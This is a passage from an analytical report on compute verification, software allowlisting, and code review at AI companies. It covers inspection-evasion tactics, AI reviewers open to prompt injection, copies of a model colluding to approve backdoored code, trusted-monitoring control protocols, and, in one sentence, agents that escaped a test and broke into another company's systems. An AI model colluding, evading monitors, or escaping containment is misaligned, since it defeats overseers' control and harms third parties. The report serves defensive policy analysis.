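An operator can also hide forbidden work inside a known data centre. Petrie and Aarne give the example of a developer who claims to use 80% of its accelerators to serve customers and 20% for training, but actually uses all of them for one large training run. An inspector could compare the declared work with the data centre's power use or total computing capacity. If serving customers should need 10 megawatts and that part of the building uses 14, the extra power may be going to undeclared work. An operator might evade this check by adding useless calculations to its declared work and later replacing them with forbidden ones, so that power use stays the same.

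An inspector can also check for a hidden model by filling all of an accelerator's memory with random data and then asking for samples at short notice. If the operator has kept a model there, some of the random data won't fit, and fetching it from elsewhere causes a measurable delay. Cankaya estimates that the check would take tens of minutes for the main memory of a group of servers and hours for their disks, and the accelerators couldn't do other work in the meantime.

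The operator has secrets to protect too, including model weights and customers' conversations, so MIRI's design keeps the isolated computers inside the operator's building. A dishonest inspector's computer could still leak information slowly, one bit at a time, by deliberately giving wrong answers to stop verdicts from leaving. Cankaya suggests letting the operator demand an investigation once such faults exceed a limit. Petrie's licences also raise a small concern of this kind, because each request sends about 10 kilobytes of random-looking numbers out of a data centre that may otherwise be sealed off.

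### Readiness and cost

| Proposal | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks (Petrie) | Years to design and make the chips, and longer for them to replace older ones | About 0.5% of the chip's area |
| Workload certificates in software (Petrie and Aarne) | Possible in the near term | No figure |
| FlexHEG added to existing accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 2 to 4 years if it is easy to integrate | $10 million to $100 million for development |
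| FlexHEG built into new accelerators (Petrie and Aarne) | 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work | No separate figure |
| MIRI's design (Cankaya) | Target of weeks or months to deploy | Target of less than 10% of the monitored hardware's cost, ideally less than 1% |

The range for built-in FlexHEG combines two estimates. Petrie and Aarne guess that it would take one to four years to change all the leading designs. They then use figures from the research organisation Epoch AI to estimate that older accelerators stop being useful for the most advanced AI 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. The second period would be longer if growth in computing power slowed, because operators would have more reason to keep old chips.

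The authors wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large data centres by 2027. Their report came out in April 2025, so even under the two-to-four-year estimate, 2027 is the earliest likely date. They suggested that operators might accept an overhead of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances and 5% if regulations required it, but they had no finished system to measure. Encryption alone could take up much of that allowance. By their rough calculation, encrypting all the data that an H100 exchanges over its fastest links to other accelerators would take about 3% of its computing power.

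Cankaya's figures are also goals. Companies already sell network taps for stock exchanges and telephone networks, but nobody has yet built some important parts of the design, such as the hardwired filter that would remove hidden messages from network traffic. The two countries would also need a safe way to install and power the taps.

### Chip security in Congress

US legislators have concentrated on where chips are, mainly to stop smuggling to China. Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that advanced AI chips sent abroad be trackable. According to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, chip makers would also have to tell the government if they suspected chips had reached prohibited users.

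In early December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The package also included two bills on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. As of November, the Trump administration had discussed the measures with lawmakers but not endorsed them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

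These reports do not describe any requirement for chips to refuse unapproved work. However, the version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed earlier in 2026 told the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). The Senate has passed a separate bill to reward whistleblowers, one of the approaches that Baker and colleagues recommend. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers could receive 10% to 30% of the fines collected.

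One way to track a chip is to time its reply to a message from a server at a known location. The chip signs the reply to prove its identity. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server, because light could not have made a longer round trip in that time. Replies to several servers narrow down the location. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports a successful demonstration with H100s.

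### NVIDIA's position

NVIDIA has publicly opposed any built-in means of disabling its chips. In August 2025, its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the company's GPUs do not and should not have kill switches or backdoors. He argued that such features would create permanent flaws that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He distinguished them from optional software that the user controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

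An attacker who took control of the authoriser could stop every chip that depended on it, which is a serious objection to a licence. Petrie's proposals for shared keys and longer licences reduce this danger but don't remove it. The objection is weaker against workload certificates or network taps, which can't turn anything off.

NVIDIA has become more willing to accept tracking. According to Eastland, an industry group that includes NVIDIA had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. But on November 30, 2026, NVIDIA said it would require firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI computing power, known as "neoclouds", to use its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) describes this as part of a wider effort to comply with export controls.

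Fleet Intelligence already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, far more than any trial of the mechanisms that researchers have proposed. But it is a much weaker check. According to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, it is a small program on the customer's server, with no locator built into the chip and no remote off switch. It collects basic information about the GPUs and their servers and sends it to a service that NVIDIA runs.

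A customer who wanted to move chips secretly would have reason to remove or interfere with the program. NVIDIA also plans to inspect customers' sites in person. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company had not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

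## What the gate costs and who controls it

Whether the gate is on an office PC or inside an accelerator, somebody has to approve new programs and update the list while other people wait. Australia made allowlisting mandatory for government agencies in the early 2010s, so it publishes unusually detailed figures on how well organisations manage this work.

### Compliance in the Australian government

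Every year, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) asks federal bodies how far they have implemented the Essential Eight, a set of security measures that includes application control. For ASD's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2025), 180 bodies replied, a participation rate of 94%. The table shows how many reported reaching at least level two on a maturity scale from zero to three.

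| Financial year | Application control at level two or higher | All eight measures at level two or higher |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 57% | 25% |
| 2023–24 | 36% | 15% |
| 2024–25 | 48% | 22% |

Since July 2022, the government's core departments and agencies have had to reach level two in all eight measures. They made up 101 of the 180 respondents. The rest were bodies such as government companies, which don't have to meet that requirement, so the table doesn't show how many agencies broke the rule.

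Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, is harder to achieve than application control, and only 34% of the bodies reached level two for it. But 81% reached level two for restricting Office macros, probably because an administrator can change a macro setting once for everybody but has to revisit an allowlist whenever the software changes.

In November 2023, ASD made level two stricter, partly because attackers were misusing approved programs. To meet it, organisations now had to review their rules every year and use Microsoft's recommended block rules, which had previously been required only at level three. An agency could therefore lose its rating without changing anything on its computers, so the drop in 2023–24 doesn't mean that allowlists got worse.

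Chris Horlyck, ASD's head of cyber security resilience, acknowledged this problem in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. In October 2026, ASD launched the framework's successor, the ASD Essentials. Horlyck said it would separate the controls from a fixed series of levels, so that agencies no longer appear to go backwards when new attack methods emerge.

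The figures may also be too high, because the bodies rate themselves and can count a substitute measure they consider equally protective. Auditors who checked such claims have often disagreed with them.

### Why agencies fall short

The Australian National Audit Office examined three large agencies for its 2017 *Cybersecurity Follow-up Audit* and concluded that only the Department of Human Services had implemented its allowlist effectively. The tax office drew up an allowlisting strategy only while the audit was under way. The immigration department had a strategy but did not follow it. iTnews reported in *ATO and Immigration fail audit, aren't 'cyber resilient'* that the department let more than 1,400 users bypass the allowlist to give them more flexibility.

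Those exceptions were a serious weakness. An attacker who sends malicious attachments to a whole department needs only one of the 1,400 to open an attachment. Exceptions also tend to accumulate, because the person who asks for one benefits immediately and nobody has much reason to ask for its removal.

Parliament has had a similar difficulty. The department that runs its computers blamed a gap in its Essential Eight coverage on the "highly varied" software it has to offer politicians, according to iTnews' *Parliament's 'unique' IT needs blamed for ASD Essential Eight shortfall*. The department argued that ordinary government departments can impose restrictions more easily. This is plausible, since an administrator can't easily refuse software to a member of parliament.

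A 2026 audit found deeper problems on the same network, which has 4,817 users and 10,951 devices. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that seven of the eight measures were below the required standard. The department relied on substitute measures that did not cover all its systems. It had not finished identifying its key systems, its inventories were out of date, and many of its IT staff had left in the previous 18 months. An organisation with such gaps will struggle to maintain any allowlist, because nobody can approve software they don't know about, and knowledge of why old rules were made is lost when staff leave.

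Old technology is another common obstacle. A program from 2005, for instance, may have no signature, so an administrator has to approve it by hash or folder. In the 2025 survey, 59% of the bodies said old technology had affected their ability to implement the Essential Eight, down from 71% a year earlier. They most often blamed a lack of money or the absence of a workable replacement.

Agencies can fix these problems, but slowly. The immigration department blamed its failure on a merger with the customs service, according to iTnews' *Immigration blames Customs merger for cyber security fail*. It met the allowlisting requirement more than a year after the audit, by which time it had become part of the Department of Home Affairs, according to iTnews' *Home Affairs nears ASD Top 4 compliance*. Haste doesn't seem to help much. An earlier audit of seven agencies found that they had rushed to introduce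 allowlisting, according to iTnews' *Commonwealth IT systems vulnerable to external attack*.

### Ten thousand new builds a day

Most government employees use the same programs every day. At an AI company, researchers constantly write new ones.

As an invented example, suppose an AI company has 500 researchers, each of whom launches 20 new builds a day. (A build is a new version of a program, ready to run.) If a person has to spend ten minutes reviewing each one, the daily work is

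500 × 20 × 10 minutes = 100,000 minutes, or about 1,667 hours

A reviewer who could concentrate for six hours a day would review 36 builds, so the company would need about 278 full-time reviewers, more than one for every two researchers. At $100 an hour, they would cost about $42 million over 250 working days. A company that spends billions on accelerators could afford that, but it might not find 278 people who understand the code and are willing to review it full-time.

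The delay might do more damage than the expense. A researcher often needs the result of one experiment to design the next. If each approval took half an hour, a series of 20 builds, each based on the result of the last, would involve ten hours of waiting. The researcher would either run fewer experiments or combine several changes in each build, which would make the builds harder to review.

A build system that signs its output automatically avoids nearly all of this. If each signature took two seconds, all 10,000 would take less than six hours of computer time, which the company could split across machines. The gate could then block any program that didn't come from the build system, including malware that an intruder had copied onto a server. The company would also have a record of who submitted each program and which source code it came from.

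But an automatic signature shows only where a program came from. The build system would also sign code that an intruder had inserted, as happened at SolarWinds.

The company could combine the two methods, as the SL5 draft suggests, by confining unreviewed code to isolated machines. If only 2% of the builds needed access to the most valuable weights, people would have to review 200 a day, which is about 33 hours of work and would require six reviewers. The number of reviewers needed therefore depends mainly on how much work the company can do without those weights.

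### When AI writes most of the code

Coding agents increase the amount of code to review without increasing the number of reviewers. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared projects in May. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how carefully people checked the code.

The best evidence on review comes from a different company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told engineers to double their output within a year with the help of AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws on the firm's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which another developer normally reviews before it is added.

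The firm roughly reached its target after ten months. The average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests in April 2026, up from 21.2 a month in early 2025, and the firm labelled about 90% of them AI-written. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
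|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers may have read some of those changes carefully, but a doubled workload makes that less likely. A gate like Google's, which typically requires a second engineer to review the source code, would have blocked nearly a third of the firm's changes.

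The code did not get noticeably worse. The share of changes that developers later reversed fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to fix a bug than to add a feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. He et al. interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects. The measures are especially weak evidence about security, because a well-made backdoor doesn't break anything, so nobody has a reason to reverse the change that introduced it.

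The study covers one firm that was unusually keen on AI and let its developers use it without limit. An AI company has stronger reasons to insist on human review of sensitive code, but it also has more code to review and the same temptation to approve it without comment.

### Can AI reviewers replace people?

An AI reviewer could read all 10,000 builds in the invented example. If it approved 99% of the harmless ones and sent the rest to people, they would have about 100 builds to examine. This would reduce their work from 1,667 hours a day to 17, which three people could do.

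The operator would then have to trust the reviewer as well as the programmer. An attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in the code's comments, a form of prompt injection. If the reviewer is a model that anyone can use, the attacker can also keep altering the code in private until the model approves it, as malware authors do when they test their code against antivirus products.

When a company uses the same model to write and review code, the two copies are likely to overlook the same mistakes. If the model has harmful aims of its own, one copy might also knowingly approve malicious code from another. In 2023, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, tested setups in which a weaker model, which they assumed was not malicious, checked code from a stronger one that might insert backdoors, and people reviewed a limited number of the most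 suspicious cases. Using a weaker model reduces the risk of collusion, but that model may fail to understand the stronger one's code.

Even a good reviewer's value depends on what happens after it catches something. Suppose it catches 95% of malicious builds. If the author can keep submitting them, and the reviewer's mistakes are independent, at least one of 20 malicious builds gets through 64% of the time. If the operator suspends the author after the first detection, the author usually gets a single attempt, which succeeds 5% of the time. However, the operator can't suspend everybody whose build is flagged, because in this example the reviewer flags about 100 harmless builds a day. People have to work out which alarms are real, so their judgement still limits what the gate can achieve.

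AI reviewers are probably worth using anyway, because without them most builds would realistically get no review. But their approval is a poor reason to give code more access than it would otherwise have. A company that moved experiments out of isolation because an AI had approved them would be relying on the reviewer in the cases where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Who pays and who benefits

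The company that runs a gate bears the whole cost, but others get much of the benefit. For example, when OpenAI's agents escaped from their test in July 2026, they broke into another company's systems.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a gate costs a company $42 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. The incident would cost the company $1 billion and everybody else $9 billion. The gate saves the company $10 million a year on average, so the company loses $32 million a year by installing it. But the gate saves the company and everybody else a combined $100 million a year on average, more than twice its cost. If the company were legally liable for the harm to others, it would have good reason to pay for the gate.

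If a gate slows a company's research by 10%, the company falls about five weeks behind a rival without one over a year. If both install the gate, neither falls behind the other. Both might prefer that outcome, but each might still decline to install the gate first.

Two AI companies addressed this problem in their safety policies. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic would then add little to the overall risk. It promised that in that case it would publicly acknowledge the danger and press the US government for regulation. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and that it would still be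 more protective than its competitor.

The reasoning makes sense for each company separately, but it could pull every company's standards down to those of the least careful. A rule for all of them would remove the disadvantage of going first, which is an argument for the industry-wide requirement that OpenAI proposed in November 2026. Companies in other countries might still ignore it.

Companies have some incentives to use the gate. A company whose weights are stolen loses its lead to the thief, so one that skips security to save five weeks may lose much more later. Companies therefore have better reasons to protect their own weights than to protect outsiders from their agents. Competition also doesn't always stop companies from accepting delays. OpenAI accepted one when it held back its largest training run in August 2026.

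How a company measures success also affects whether it notices a decline in code review. The firm that He and colleagues studied judged its AI programme by the number of merged pull requests. A manager who looked only at that number would have seen the extra output but not the thinner review.

### The trusted-computing dispute

Whoever decides what goes on the list can also use it for other purposes. People argued about this at length in the early 2000s, when computer makers began putting the forerunners of today's TPM chips into PCs.

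An alliance that included Intel, IBM and Microsoft designed the chip, which lets a PC prove what software it has loaded. In 2002, Microsoft announced a related project, Palladium, which would create a protected area of the PC where programs could store data that the rest of Windows could not read. The companies called the approach "trusted computing".

Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, became its best-known critic. He argued that it would protect software companies and record labels from the PC's owner at least as much as it protected the owner from criminals. His argument about competition went roughly like this:

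1. A word processor can encrypt each document so that only the same program, running unaltered, can open it.
2. A rival company can no longer write a program that reads those documents.
3. A customer who wants to switch has to convert or abandon years of files.
4. The supplier can raise its price by nearly as much as switching would cost.

If a law firm could move to a free word processor by spending $20,000 on training, its current supplier couldn't charge much more than $20,000 without losing the firm. If locked documents raised the switching cost to $200,000, the supplier could charge far more for the same product. Anderson also warned that a company that controls the program could censor a particular document remotely by making the program refuse to open it, perhaps on a court's orders.

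David Safford of IBM replied that critics had confused the chip with what others might build on it. He said the chip only stored keys and measurements, could not stop any program from running, and came with an off switch. He added that it was a poor tool for protecting films and music, because its designers had not tried to make it resist hardware attacks by its owner. Anderson answered that the off switch would be of little use once important programs and services required the chip.

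Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought most of the technology could benefit users. He objected mainly to attestation, which lets a website or a software company insist on a particular program. In 2003 he proposed a compromise called "owner override", which would let the owner tell the chip to attest to software other than what was running. A user could then open a website with any browser, while a virus still couldn't deceive the owner.

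The override would be a good feature in a home PC, but it would make attestation useless to an inspector, who needs an answer that the owner can't falsify. Whether owners should have this power depends on who they are and who is asking for the attestation. Anderson worried about large companies' power over ordinary users. When a government inspects an AI data centre, the owner is the large company, so the case for a check it can't override is stronger. The customers who rent that company's machines are more like the users Anderson worried about.

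Microsoft never released Palladium in the form it had announced, and ordinary documents did not become locked to one word processor. TPM chips became standard anyway, and home users mostly encounter them through disk encryption. Anderson's predictions therefore look too pessimistic for PCs, although the public criticism may have helped prevent what he feared.

His point about the off switch applies better to phones. An Android owner can often install a different operating system, but Google offers app developers a service that reports whether a phone runs approved software, and many banking apps don't work on phones that fail this check. An owner who switches can therefore lose access to their bank account on the phone.

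### App stores and the courts

Apple controls the list for the iPhone and earns a commission of up to 30% on many of the sales made through it. Epic Games, maker of the game *Fortnite*, sued Apple over this arrangement in 2020.

Apple argued that a single store with human reviewers kept malware off iPhones. Epic pointed out that Macs are reasonably safe even though they run software from outside Apple's store. It also produced a message from an Apple fraud engineer comparing the company's app review to a plastic butter knife in a gunfight.

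Apple won most of the case. In 2021, the judge found that Epic had not proved that Apple was an illegal monopolist, and in 2023 an appeals court accepted security and privacy as legitimate reasons for Apple's restrictions. But the judge also ruled that Apple had broken California law by stopping developers from telling users about cheaper ways to pay. In 2025, she found that Apple had deliberately disobeyed her order to let them do so.

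Epic did better against Google. In December 2023, a jury decided that Google had an illegal monopoly over the distribution of Android apps, and an appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025. Android has always been more open than the iPhone, but Google had made deals with phone makers and developers that discouraged rival stores, and the jury could treat those deals as evidence that Google was trying to suppress competition.

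Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to allow other app marketplaces, though Apple still checks their apps for malware. The party that keeps the allowlist therefore doesn't have to be the only seller. Apple objects that this basic check is less thorough than a full App Store review, so users who get apps elsewhere have less protection.

Small developers can lose out even when the gatekeeper charges little. In August 2025, Google announced that certified Android phones would only install apps from developers who had verified their identity, starting with four countries in September 2026. Google said this would make it harder for criminals to return under a new name after it removed their malware. F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for open-source apps, warned that the rule would end its project, because it can't force developers to register and can't claim their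 apps as its own. Google later promised to let experienced users install apps from unverified developers after seeing a warning.

### Open models and small developers

An allowlist of AI models would raise the same issues, and fewer people could afford the approval fee. If approving one version of a model cost $50,000, a company with a million customers would pay five cents per customer. A university group whose model has 1,000 users would pay $50 per user, so the fee might stop only the university group.

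The gate would harm open-weight models most, because much of their value comes from versions that other people make. A popular open model may have thousands of fine-tuned and compressed versions, most of them made by people with no budget for testing, while a company with a closed model would need approval for only a few releases a year.

Supporters of strict control can reply that a developer can't withdraw open weights after somebody discovers a danger, so a check before release is more important for them than for a model that stays on the developer's own servers. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration considered this argument in a July 2024 report, and recommended that the government monitor the risks of open weights and be ready to act, but not restrict them yet. Models have become much more capable since then, which strengthens the case for a check, at least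 for the most powerful ones.

Such a list would need safeguards against its keeper's conflicts of interest. An AI company should not decide whether a rival's model may run, and a government could use the list to block a model whose output criticised it. Published criteria, deadlines for decisions, written reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal would make abuse harder. A log of refusals would also help, because public logs of approvals, like Apple's for its AI servers, let outsiders notice a bad program that was approved but not a good one that was refused.

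Another safeguard is to divide the decision among several bodies, but it makes a large difference how many of them must approve. Suppose five bodies examine each model independently, and each wrongly approves 1% of the dangerous models and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless ones.

| Approvals needed | Dangerous models that get through | Harmless models refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five | 4.9% | Almost none |
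| Three of the five | About 0.001% | About 0.1% |
| All five | Almost none | 22.6% |

The first rule resembles the system of certificate authorities, in which a criminal needs to deceive only one authority. The last rule gives each body a veto. Requiring approval from three of the five bodies guards well against both problems, and no single body can block a competitor or a critic. But the bodies would probably use similar tests and make similar mistakes, so the real figures would be worse. A small developer might also have to pay for five examinations instead of one.
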